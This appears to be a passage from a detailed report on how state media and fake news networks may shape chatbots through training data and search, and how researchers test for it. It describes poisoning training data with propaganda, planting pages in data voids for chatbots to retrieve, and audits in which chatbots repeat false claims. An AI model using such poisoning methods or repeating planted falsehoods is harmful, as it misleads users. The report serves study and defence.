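Study 1 is the search of CulturaX that found state text in 1.64% of Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. A match required substantial overlap in five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cutoff and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying. Most matching documents shared only passages with the state articles.

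In study 2, Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. This suggests that the companies' training data contained the phrases, but they circulate too widely for the result to show which pages they came from.

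### The added-training experiment

Study 3 comes closest to measuring an effect. The researchers took Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. They trained one copy on news that the state had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

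OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the further-trained models' answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model after the same post-training. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less. Because the unscripted articles covered similar events, the gap between the two news sets suggests that the state's wording or framing mattered, not just the subject.

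Training on 64,000 documents produced clear differences in the answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

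The figure of 6,400 articles, like Souly and colleagues' 250, is easy to quote misleadingly. Those articles made up all of the added training up to that point, whereas in a normal corpus they would be scattered among billions of other documents. They also came last in the model's training, and more recent training text tends to influence models more. Waight and colleagues say that they don't know how closely the procedure resembles commercial training, and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They also repeated it with the newer Llama 3.1.

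The 80% is a win rate, so it doesn't measure how much the answers differed. Slightly warmer answers could produce the same figure as outright denials. The win rate also can't be compared with Graf and colleagues' 11 or 19 points, because those came from comparing the probabilities of prepared answers.

### The audits of commercial models

If commercial models learned from state media, they should favour the Chinese government more when they answer in Chinese. In study 4, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, all translated into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

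The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The Chinese answers were more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Study 5 found the same tendency with 822 prompts that real ChatGPT users wrote about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and with 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

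The researchers controlled the language of each question, so the language caused the difference, but they couldn't control the companies' training data. State media may explain the gap, but so may censorship, which removes criticism from Chinese websites, or differences in how the companies post-trained their models in each language. The near-even result for questions about other subjects rules out the simplest alternative, that Chinese answers are more positive about everything.

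Study 6 tests whether the pattern extends beyond China, using 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The four models answered questions about each country's government and leaders in the national language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. In the countries with the freest media, there was little difference, or the English answers tended to be slightly more favourable.

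This weakens another alternative explanation, that people everywhere write kindly about their own country. The pattern also held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. But countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text they have online, and 37 countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The study is therefore good evidence that the pattern exists, but much weaker evidence about what causes it.

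The audits ran between November 2023 and early 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Waight and colleagues repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 for a companion website, using the models that were current when the paper came out. The six studies together are good evidence that state media can shift commercial models, but they don't measure how much of the gap between languages comes from state media.

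### Why a new institute is different

The Chinese state has advantages that a newly invented institute lacks. Newspapers across the country print its scripts, and many other websites repeat them. The state can also suppress competing accounts, which reduces the amount of accurate text, while an operator of fake websites can only add text.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of one kind of content, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. They found signs that official vaccine schedules influence models too, so the institution doesn't have to be a state broadcaster.

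The organizations from earlier sections meet these conditions to different degrees. The Burke Institute copied articles by many authors on many subjects, so a model has little consistent wording to learn from them. The Hanover Institute repeated itself often, but in the period the Guardian counted, it published only 124 reports, in English and on one of the world's most heavily covered subjects. The Pravda network publishes much more, and its portals in smaller languages come closest to meeting the third condition. Graf and colleagues warn that the available text may be easier to saturate in a language with few web pages.

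A large archive of state text is thus a poor substitute for a synthetic organization, even if both carry the same message. If Pravda republishes a Russian state article that already appears on hundreds of sites, its copy adds little to what a model would have learned from the others. Pravda's effect is the difference between a model trained with its pages and one trained without them, with the other copies included in both.

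### An estimate for one organization

A rough estimate starts with the number of tokens about a particular claim. Suppose 2,200 of the English Pravda pages survive filtering, the estimate at a 5.5% survival rate, and each has 500 tokens. The total is 1.1 million tokens, about twice the amount of inserted text that shifted Graf and colleagues' largest base model by 11.2 points.

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, those pages would be about 0.00001% of the text, roughly 1/90 of the lowest share in that experiment. The pages look influential by count but irrelevant by share. The base-model results followed the count at least partly, so the investigator can't dismiss the pages just because their share is tiny.

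But Pravda's articles cover thousands of stories. If 1% of the surviving pages make a particular claim, only 22 pages and 11,000 tokens support it. That is less than half of the 26,000 tokens that Graf and colleagues used in their smallest test. Those 26,000 tokens shifted their smallest base model by 3.0 points and its post-trained version by 1.8. Much of a news article is also about other things, while every passage inserted in the experiment argued for one company.

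On these assumptions, the English pages alone would probably have little effect on how a chatbot answers questions about a well-covered subject. The estimate is much less certain for an invented story that nobody else covers, because no experiment here tested one. Copies on other sites and in other languages would add to the total, so an investigator who wants to know the effect of the message, not just of Pravda, should include them.

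### Measuring the effect directly

A training experiment could replace most of these assumptions. The investigator would continue training three copies of an open base model that predates the organization. The first would train on ordinary web text mixed with the organization's surviving pages, in realistic numbers and at random positions. The second would train on the same web text mixed with real outlets' articles on the same subjects and from the same dates, and the third on the web text alone. All three would then go through the same post-training.

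Training a model on any additional text about a subject may change its answers. In study 3, even training on ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Without the second copy, the investigator could mistake an effect of the subject for an effect of the organization.

Detecting a small effect requires many test questions. Suppose that each question gives an independent yes-or-no result and that a clean model scores about 50%. The investigator would need about 310 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11.2-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, and about 7,400 to detect a shift of 2.3 points, the size that remained after post-training. Asking both models the same questions would lower these figures. The investigator should also repeat the training with different random orders of the text, because two clean models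 can differ by a few points.

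## Testing a released model for text it was trained on

A training experiment can show what an organization's text might do to a model, but not whether a particular company's model was trained on it. Most companies keep their training data secret, so an investigator usually has to look for traces of the text in the model's output. The usual method is a memorization test, in which the investigator gives the model the opening of a known passage and checks whether it produces the rest.

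### Running a memorization test

The investigator first picks passages that the organization published before the model's training cutoff. They should be distinctive, because a model can finish a stock phrase without having seen the page. The investigator then gives the model the first part of each passage and compares its continuation with the real ending.

An exact match is too strict a standard, since one changed comma would fail it. In their study of Chinese state media, Waight and colleagues instead used edit distance, which counts the characters that somebody would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

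normalized edit distance = number of changes / length of the longer text

They counted a phrase as memorized if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could differ in up to seven characters. They chose this cutoff after research assistants judged a sample of pairs by hand and found that looser matches were much less likely to be real copies.

The investigator also needs a control group of similar passages that the model can't have seen, such as articles from comparable publications that came out after the model's training data ended. The control group shows how often the model succeeds by guessing. Newer articles may mention new people and events, which makes them harder to guess, so the investigator should choose passages whose endings don't mention them.

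Another check is to give the organization's passages to an older model whose training data ends before they appeared. If the older model completes as many of them as the released model does, the passages are easy to guess or their words come from an earlier source.

### An example with a control group

Suppose a model completes 12 of 100 passages from a fake institute and 9 of 100 control passages. Without the controls, the 12 completions could be mistaken for evidence of training, but the comparison doesn't show that the model learned from the institute's pages. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5.5 to 11.5. If the model were equally good at both kinds of passage, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions in over half of such tests.

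It doesn't show the opposite either. If the true rates were 12% and 9%, the investigator would need about 1,600 passages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing passages that are harder to guess works better than testing thousands of easy ones. If the endings are so long and specific that the model completes none of the 100 controls, completing 12 of the institute's passages would be strong evidence that it had seen those words. The chance that all 12 would fall in the institute's group by luck is about 1 in 5,800. The test would not show which website the words came from.

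### Why a base model is better

A base model suits this test because it has learned only to continue text. Post-training teaches an assistant to answer the user, so it may comment on the passage or refuse to continue it.

Refusals can hide a lot of memorized text. The commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested refused to continue an average of 63 of 1,000 state media phrases, about as many as they completed. The researchers left refusals out of their rates, so they didn't count phrases that a model had memorized but wouldn't continue. Assistants also differ in what they refuse. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word*, GPT-4.1 wouldn't continue past a novel's first chapter, while three other assistants reproduced most of the book.

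### DFRLab's tests on Llama

DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models available to the public. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and examined the text the model generated next.

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| RT's January 2023 article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | Almost word for word |
| A press release for a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Almost word for word |
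| Announcements by public-relations firms linked to Glassbridge | Correct phone numbers and addresses |
| Glassbridge's news pages | No matching text |
| Articles from RRN, the Doppelganger outlet | No matching text |

The RT result is good evidence that Llama learned the article's text, because an opening sentence has too many possible continuations for the model to have guessed the right one by chance. DFRLab thinks the model memorized the article because Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times. This is plausible because models memorize repeated text more often. But other sites republish RT's articles, so the model may have learned this one partly or entirely from their copies.

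Where Llama learned the CGTN press release is even less clear. DFRLab presents it as a text that reached the model through Glassbridge's sites, but its illustration credits PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases to many outlets. The model could have learned the release from any of them. DFRLab also notes that Llama kept giving the documentary's correct title, "The Legacy of War", when the testers changed its settings. That title would be fairly easy to guess for a film about the Iraq War, and DFRLab reports no control passages to show how easy. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization because nobody could guess them.

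Llama's failure to recite RRN's passages is weak evidence that they were missing from its training data. Models can recite only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Larger models memorize more, but if Llama could recite 1% of RRN's passages, a test of 20 would still find none of them 82% of the time. An investigator would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. DFRLab doesn't report how many passages it tried.

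The test also can't show whether models have learned from Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after Llama's training data ends in December 2023. An investigator could test Llama now on Pravda text from before that date, including articles from the portals for Russian and Ukrainian readers that predate the "pravda" sites, but the result would reveal little about the newer sites. Testing those requires a large base model with more recent training data.

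### Current commercial models

Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, built the paper's companion website, which repeats the phrase test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

According to the site's page *Memorization Evidence*, each model received the first half of each of 2,000 twenty-word phrases, 1,000 typical of state media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. The cutoff for edit distance was again 0.4. In the original test, models had completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. In the follow-up, newer and larger models had higher rates, and models again completed state phrases more often than the other phrases.

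Changes in the method may explain part of the increase. The original scoring compared the real ending only with the start of the model's continuation. Current models often begin with a comment, so the new scoring looks for the best match anywhere in the continuation. Messing also rescored the old models' answers this way, but the new models could write up to 256 tokens and the old ones only 64, which gives the new models more places for a chance match. Only the new models received an instruction to continue the text without commenting.

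These changes matter less for the comparison between state phrases and general phrases, because each model completed both under the same conditions. But the general phrases come from web pages that the models probably also learned from, so they can't serve as a control group of unseen text. They measure how well a model has memorized ordinary web text, not how often it guesses correctly.

Some phrases in both groups are also formulaic. The general phrases that models completed perfectly include a common notice that republishing an article doesn't imply endorsing its views. The memorized state phrases include party slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds", which appear in many speeches and articles. Waight and colleagues found that the state phrases were less predictable than the general ones, so guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups.

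Waight and colleagues disclose on the companion site that Messing joined Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, after the journal accepted the paper.

### Longer passages and failed tests

Waight and colleagues ran a more demanding test that gives more evidence about whole articles. They chose 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 Chinese newspapers on a single day, and took three consecutive sentences at random from each. They gave the first half of each passage to the five models in the original study: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. Together, the models reproduced 37 different passages. Claude Opus reproduced 26 and Claude Sonnet only one.

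Thirty-seven long passages are better evidence that the models learned from the articles' full text than hundreds of slogans are. But they are only 0.6% of the passages tested, even though dozens of newspapers had printed each one. A fake institute's article that appears on a single site is much less likely to pass such a test, so it would probably fail even if it was in the training data.

A failed memorization test also doesn't rule out influence, because a model can learn a claim from many differently worded pages without memorizing any of them. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, models trained to prefer one company kept that preference on questions with new wording. Conversely, a model that recites a text won't necessarily affirm its claims when asked about them. Llama continued RT's article when given the opening sentence, but that doesn't show what it would answer if asked whether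 the laboratories existed.

### Text that appears elsewhere

The memorization test is especially misleading for a synthetic organization that republishes real scholarship, as the Burke Institute did. If a model completes one of Burke's copied articles, it may have learned the text from the scholar's original rather than from Burke's copy. An investigator who overlooks this would count the scholar's work as propaganda.

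Removing every passage that appears on another site avoids this error, but it might leave almost no text to test from an organization like Burke. The false credits are more useful because they appear only in Burke's versions. An investigator could prompt a base model with an article's title and check whether it generates the real author's name or the one Burke invented. If the model consistently generated the false name, it was probably trained on Burke's page or a copy of it. If it generated the real name, that would prove little, since the model could have been trained on both versions.

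Deduplication can remove the original article from a corpus and leave Burke's copy. A model would then have learned the scholar's words from Burke's page, but its recitation would look the same as if it had learned them from the original.

### Searching open corpora and tracing outputs

An investigator can avoid much of this guesswork when a developer publishes the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, identify Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 as the only open models whose developers have released data from every stage of training. They searched the Olmo 2 data with infini-gram, a tool that indexes trillions of tokens so that anyone can look up a sequence of any length. To check that a text was absent, they divided it into overlapping 13-token sequences and calculated:

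overlap = sequences also found in the corpus / all sequences in the text

They treated a text as absent if its overlap was below 20%. A high overlap doesn't prove that the organization's own page is in the corpus, so the investigator still has to open the matching documents and check their web addresses.

Searching Olmo 3's final corpus would show, without testing the model, whether any of the 37 English Pravda pages that DFRLab found for November 2024 got through the filters.

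*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents another tool, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool looks up the longest matching sequence from the start of each word, discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and displays the source documents. If a model repeated a false story about Ukraine, an investigator could see whether the story's wording appeared on a Pravda page in the training data.

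OLMoTrace needs access to the complete training data, and small changes in wording can hide a source from it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke an exact match, and for snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much less accurately than a competing method did. Prose differs from code, but translation or rewriting would also break exact matches.

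A match also doesn't show that a particular document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same claim from hundreds of others. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) explains that nobody had a clear way to establish which training example led a model to make a given statement. Its researchers had to insert invented facts into a model's training text to know the correct source.

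### Statistical tests of membership

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data without needing the model to reproduce it. Most of these tests measure how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text they were trained on better than other text. One of the simplest, Zlib, adjusts for repetitive writing by dividing the model's total prediction error (log loss) on the text by the text's compressed file size.

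Researchers measure the accuracy of a membership test with a statistic called AUC, the chance that the test rates a random text from the training data as more likely to have been in it than a random text from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A 2025 survey, *Beyond Data Privacy*, concluded that membership tests on pretraining data do no better than guessing when researchers design the comparison carefully.

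Shi and colleagues got slightly better results. They matched training texts with texts from outside the training data that were similar in quality, date and vocabulary where possible, then ran 18 tests on Olmo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Zlib and one more complex method tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. For pretraining text, the kind that matters most here, the best test reached only 0.61. Some collections of math problems were much easier to detect, but a think tank's articles are more like the ordinary web pages in the study.

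A score of 0.61 is of little use for judging a single article. If the scores of training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 11% of training texts. A flag would only about double the odds that the model had been trained on the article. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each text leaves a weak trace in a large model because it is used only a few times in training.

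Testing many articles together can provide stronger evidence. Under the same assumptions, the average scores of 200 training articles and 200 unseen articles would differ by about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. But a small difference in writing style between the groups could produce the same gap. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the groups, one test's AUC changed by 0.42, and on one set of math web pages the mismatch made some tests look much better and others much worse. An investigator who compares a fake institute's articles with a real newspaper's could easily make this mistake. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) notes that such group tests need examples already known to be inside and outside the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

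Copied text also complicates membership tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag texts that merely resemble training texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-copies make it unclear what "in the training data" means. A test could flag a Burke article even if the model had been trained only on the scholar's original.

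*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests can't provide proof even when they seem accurate. Calculating the false-positive rate for a particular text requires a version of the same model trained without it, which outsiders can't produce. The paper accepts verbatim extraction as sound evidence, along with two methods that require an author to prepare the text before publication. The author can watermark the text or insert a canary, which is a string chosen at random from many possible ones. With a canary, an investigator later checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the unpublished strings. An investigator can't add a watermark or canary to articles that an operator has already published, so the remaining option is to get the model to reproduce long passages that appear nowhere else.

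## Testing whether chatbots cite and repeat these sources

An organization can influence a chatbot's answers through web search even if no memorization test detects it. An investigator can audit for this by putting a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and classifying the answers. In early 2025, one audit found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers, while another found that they did so in 5%.

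### Questions and repeats

Results can depend on whether auditors ask if something happened (a neutral question) or assume that it did (a leading question). For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote one question of each kind for each of 15 false claims. One claim blamed Ukraine for damage that Russian shelling had done to a historic monastery, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Leading questions show whether a chatbot corrects its user, but they also supply the false claim, so a chatbot that accepts the claim may have got it only from the question. Auditors should therefore report results for the two kinds separately.

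An audit also needs some questions about true events that sound unlikely. If every question is about a false claim, a chatbot that answers "no" to everything will get a perfect score.

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so careful auditors ask it more than once. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, which produced 416 answers. For ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, two sessions disagreed about whether to support a claim only 3% to 4% of the time on average. Gemini's sessions disagreed 17% of the time, so a single run would have been much less reliable.

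Repeats can't make up for a lack of questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set is worth:

effective answers = Q × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

Q is the number of questions, R is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how similar the answers to one question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). In the data from Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight answers to each of three questions, in four of the eight answers to another, and in none of its answers to the remaining nine. This gives a ρ of about 0.9, so Copilot's 104 answers provided about as much information as 14 independent ones. Asking 100 questions once each would have given a far better estimate for roughly the same work.

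### Citing is not repeating

A chatbot can link to a Pravda article to debunk it, or repeat a Pravda claim without linking to anything. Auditors therefore need to record separately whether an answer links to the suspicious site, affirms the claim, rejects or questions it, and warns about the source. They should also record when a chatbot declines to answer.

Alyukov and colleagues found little overlap between answers that supported a false claim and answers that linked to Pravda. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, but only two of its answers supported a false claim.

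The other 30 answers with Pravda links did not endorse the claims, but they varied in how well they warned the reader. Ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Another ten called the claim unverified, and nine associated it with disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one identified the Pravda site itself as a known source of disinformation.

Some answers both repeat and question a claim. NPR handled these by checking whether the opening was correct, whether the body accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether the answer reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three checks counted as a debunk, one that failed all three as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention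 until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR counted muddled answers as failures, which is reasonable because many readers stop before the sixth paragraph. Counting only outright repetition would give a lower failure rate for the same answers, so an audit should report the share of muddled answers separately.

### Running the questions with search off

With search off, a chatbot has only its weights and the text of the question to work with. Asking every question both ways therefore helps separate training from retrieval:

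| Search off | Search on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Repeats it | The model learned the claim, and the retrieved pages didn't correct it |
| Doesn't repeat it | Repeats it | Retrieval brought the claim in |
| Repeats the claim | Doesn't repeat it | The retrieved pages corrected the model |
| Doesn't repeat it | Doesn't repeat it | Neither route had a visible effect |

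Suppose a chatbot repeats 12 of 200 false claims with search off and 28 with search on. Eight claims appear in both groups, so the chatbot repeated 20 claims only with search on and four only with search off. If search made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 650 tests, so retrieval is probably the main source of the increase.

The 12 claims repeated with search off don't prove that the model learned them in training, since it may have guessed or agreed with the question. As in a memorization test, the investigator needs controls, such as harmless false claims that nobody has published. If the chatbot also agrees with about 6% of these, the 12 repetitions are no evidence that it learned the claims in training.

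Public chatbots do not always let users turn search off. Developers can often access a model without its search tool, but its instructions and settings may differ from those of the public chatbot. When search is on, the investigator should also confirm that the chatbot actually searched. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, each chatbot could answer with or without searching, and all the chatbots in NPR's experiment had internet access, so neither audit can show whether an answer drew on training data or on search.

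Even when a chatbot did search, a link in its answer shows only that it found the page, which may not have changed the answer. In a stricter test, researchers would save the retrieved pages, remove the suspicious one, and ask the model to answer again from the rest.

### Two audits of Pravda claims

Sadeghi and Blachez published NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots in March 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Nukta reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

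Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025. They took five questions from NewsGuard's audit and wrote eight of their own. Of their own questions, three were about famous claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots supported the false claims in 21 of 416 answers (5%) and linked to Pravda in 34 (8%).

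| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims matching Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The overall 8% depends heavily on this mix. With only famous claims, the audit would have found no links to Pravda, and with only obscure claims, the rate would have been 12.5%. The rate also depends on which chatbots are tested. Without Copilot, it falls to 2% (6 of 312).

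The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions. If every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the 8% would be about 6% to 11%. Treating each question as one observation widens it to about 1% to 15%. Even the wider interval applies only to similar questions and the same four chatbots.

Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not publish the full set of prompts or the coding scheme for its audit, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

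The complaint about transparency is the most serious, because outsiders can't check the 33% figure without the prompts and answers. The complaint about coding is harder to assess. NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, so it did try to distinguish debunking a claim from repeating it, but nobody can judge how well without the answers.

Using obscure prompts is easier to defend, because an auditor looking for weaknesses should ask the questions most likely to expose them. But auditors are wrong to present the result as the rate at which chatbots mislead ordinary users.

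NewsGuard's choice of claims does not seem to explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting answers in the later audit had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would be only 13% (21 of 160). The rest must come from other differences, such as how the questions were worded, which chatbots were tested, how the answers were coded, or which five questions the researchers borrowed. Alyukov and colleagues used only neutral yes-or-no questions and asked for a list of sources, which may have encouraged the chatbots to check the claims.

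### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results point to data voids and give little support to the idea that Russia has successfully groomed chatbots. The chatbots cited Pravda only for narrow claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered, whereas successful grooming, they reason, would make chatbots cite it on all kinds of questions. They add that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, while an operator exploiting data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

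This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because flooding the web would produce the same pattern. Even thousands of Pravda articles may never reach the top search results for a famous claim, because the search engine has many good pages to choose from, but one article may be enough for an obscure claim. An operator who copies everything will therefore fill many data voids without targeting any of them.

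An operator can also create a data void by inventing an event or a term that nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some data voids may be artificial. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that material planted in data voids appeared in 31% of chatbots' answers.

The two explanations are compatible, because "grooming" refers to an operator's aim and "data void" to the conditions under which chatbots cite or repeat a page. Both are right if TigerWeb publishes in bulk to reach chatbots but succeeds only on neglected topics.

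The audit does provide evidence against the stronger claim that Pravda's sheer volume has made it a common source on well-known subjects. None of the 96 answers about famous claims linked to it, although they came from only three questions. But the audit provides little evidence about grooming in the narrow sense, the contamination of training data. Seventeen of the 21 supporting answers contained no Pravda link, and the chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites, or made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues consider pure invention unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims and none of the links were fabricated.

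### Later audits

NewsGuard also runs a regular audit of false claims in the news, covering many subjects besides Russia. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers that repeated false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The share was just over 28% by January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

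Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase in the first year to chatbots answering prompts they used to decline and gaining access to the web. A chatbot that declines a prompt can't repeat a false claim. Suppose it declines 30 of 100 prompts one year and repeats false claims in 18 of the other 70 answers. Its rate is 18% of all prompts but 26% of the prompts it answered. If it answers all 100 the next year and repeats false claims in 35 answers, nearly half of the rise from 18% to 35% occurs because it stopped declining prompts.

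The choice of claims can also change these rates. The January audit and NewsGuard's May 2026 test each covered 11 chatbots and ten claims, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the total. Replacing a claim that every chatbot rejects with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the rate by ten percentage points, more than the drop from 35% to 28%.

For an experiment with NewsGuard, NPR used claims that Russia, China and Iran spread between December 2025 and July 2026. In mid-July, NewsGuard's researchers asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about these claims. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has tested some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

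NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most other audits leave out. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. Chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result comes from fewer than 15 answers.

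Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when they failed than when they succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, but a data void would produce the same pattern, since a lack of reliable pages makes both bad citations and wrong answers more likely. According to NPR, a working paper by Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

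NPR's result may overstate how well chatbots handle the hardest cases, because NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every claim tested. If those fact-checks were online, the chatbots could have found them. A false story that no monitoring group has noticed would be a harder test, but auditors can't include stories they don't know about.

An academic study, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), counted the sources that chatbots cited, rather than the false claims they repeated. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat cited about 28,700 sources in total, most of them highly credible. In answers about the war in Ukraine, they cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly 75% of which were tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. Those 130 are under 0.5% of all the sources, but the total covers other subjects too, so the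 share in answers about the war must be higher. DFRLab and CheckFirst had also found that popular chatbots cited Pravda sites.

### The election sites

In October 2026 NPR tested chatbots on the races covered by the 37 election sites, which probably share one operator. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers. Gemini did not cite it in any answer.

The 19 citations make up 51% of ChatGPT's answers. A simple 95% interval uses the standard error:

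√(0.51 × 0.49 / 37) ≈ 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives about 35% to 67%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 36% to 67%.

Both intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the 37 questions were unrelated. Two questions about the same candidate may lead to the same search results, so if ChatGPT cites the network for one, it will probably do so for the other. Suppose the questions divide evenly among the network's ten candidates and ρ is 0.5 for questions about the same candidate. The earlier formula then gives 37 / (1 + 2.7 × 0.5), or about 16 effective answers, and the interval widens to about 29% to 73%.

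Asking each question only once adds to the problem, because a single round can't show how much the rate varies from day to day. When a search engine updates its index, results can change for all the questions at once. A better audit would repeat the whole set on several days.

The difference between the two chatbots is too large to be chance, even with an effective sample of about 16 answers each. Google has blocked the sites, which could explain Gemini's result if the block was already in place when NPR ran the test. Otherwise, the two chatbots may use different search indexes or rank the same pages differently.

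ChatGPT's 51% rate is far above the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found for Pravda, even though a voter might easily ask about a local candidate. Local races tend to get little news coverage, so a new site with a page on each candidate has few competitors. But the 51% is a citation rate, and an answer can cite a partisan site for something accurate, such as a candidate's previous job. Measuring harm would require checking whether the answers also repeated the sites' one-sided descriptions and whether they identified who was behind the sites.

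### Clock Tower X and "GPT framing results"

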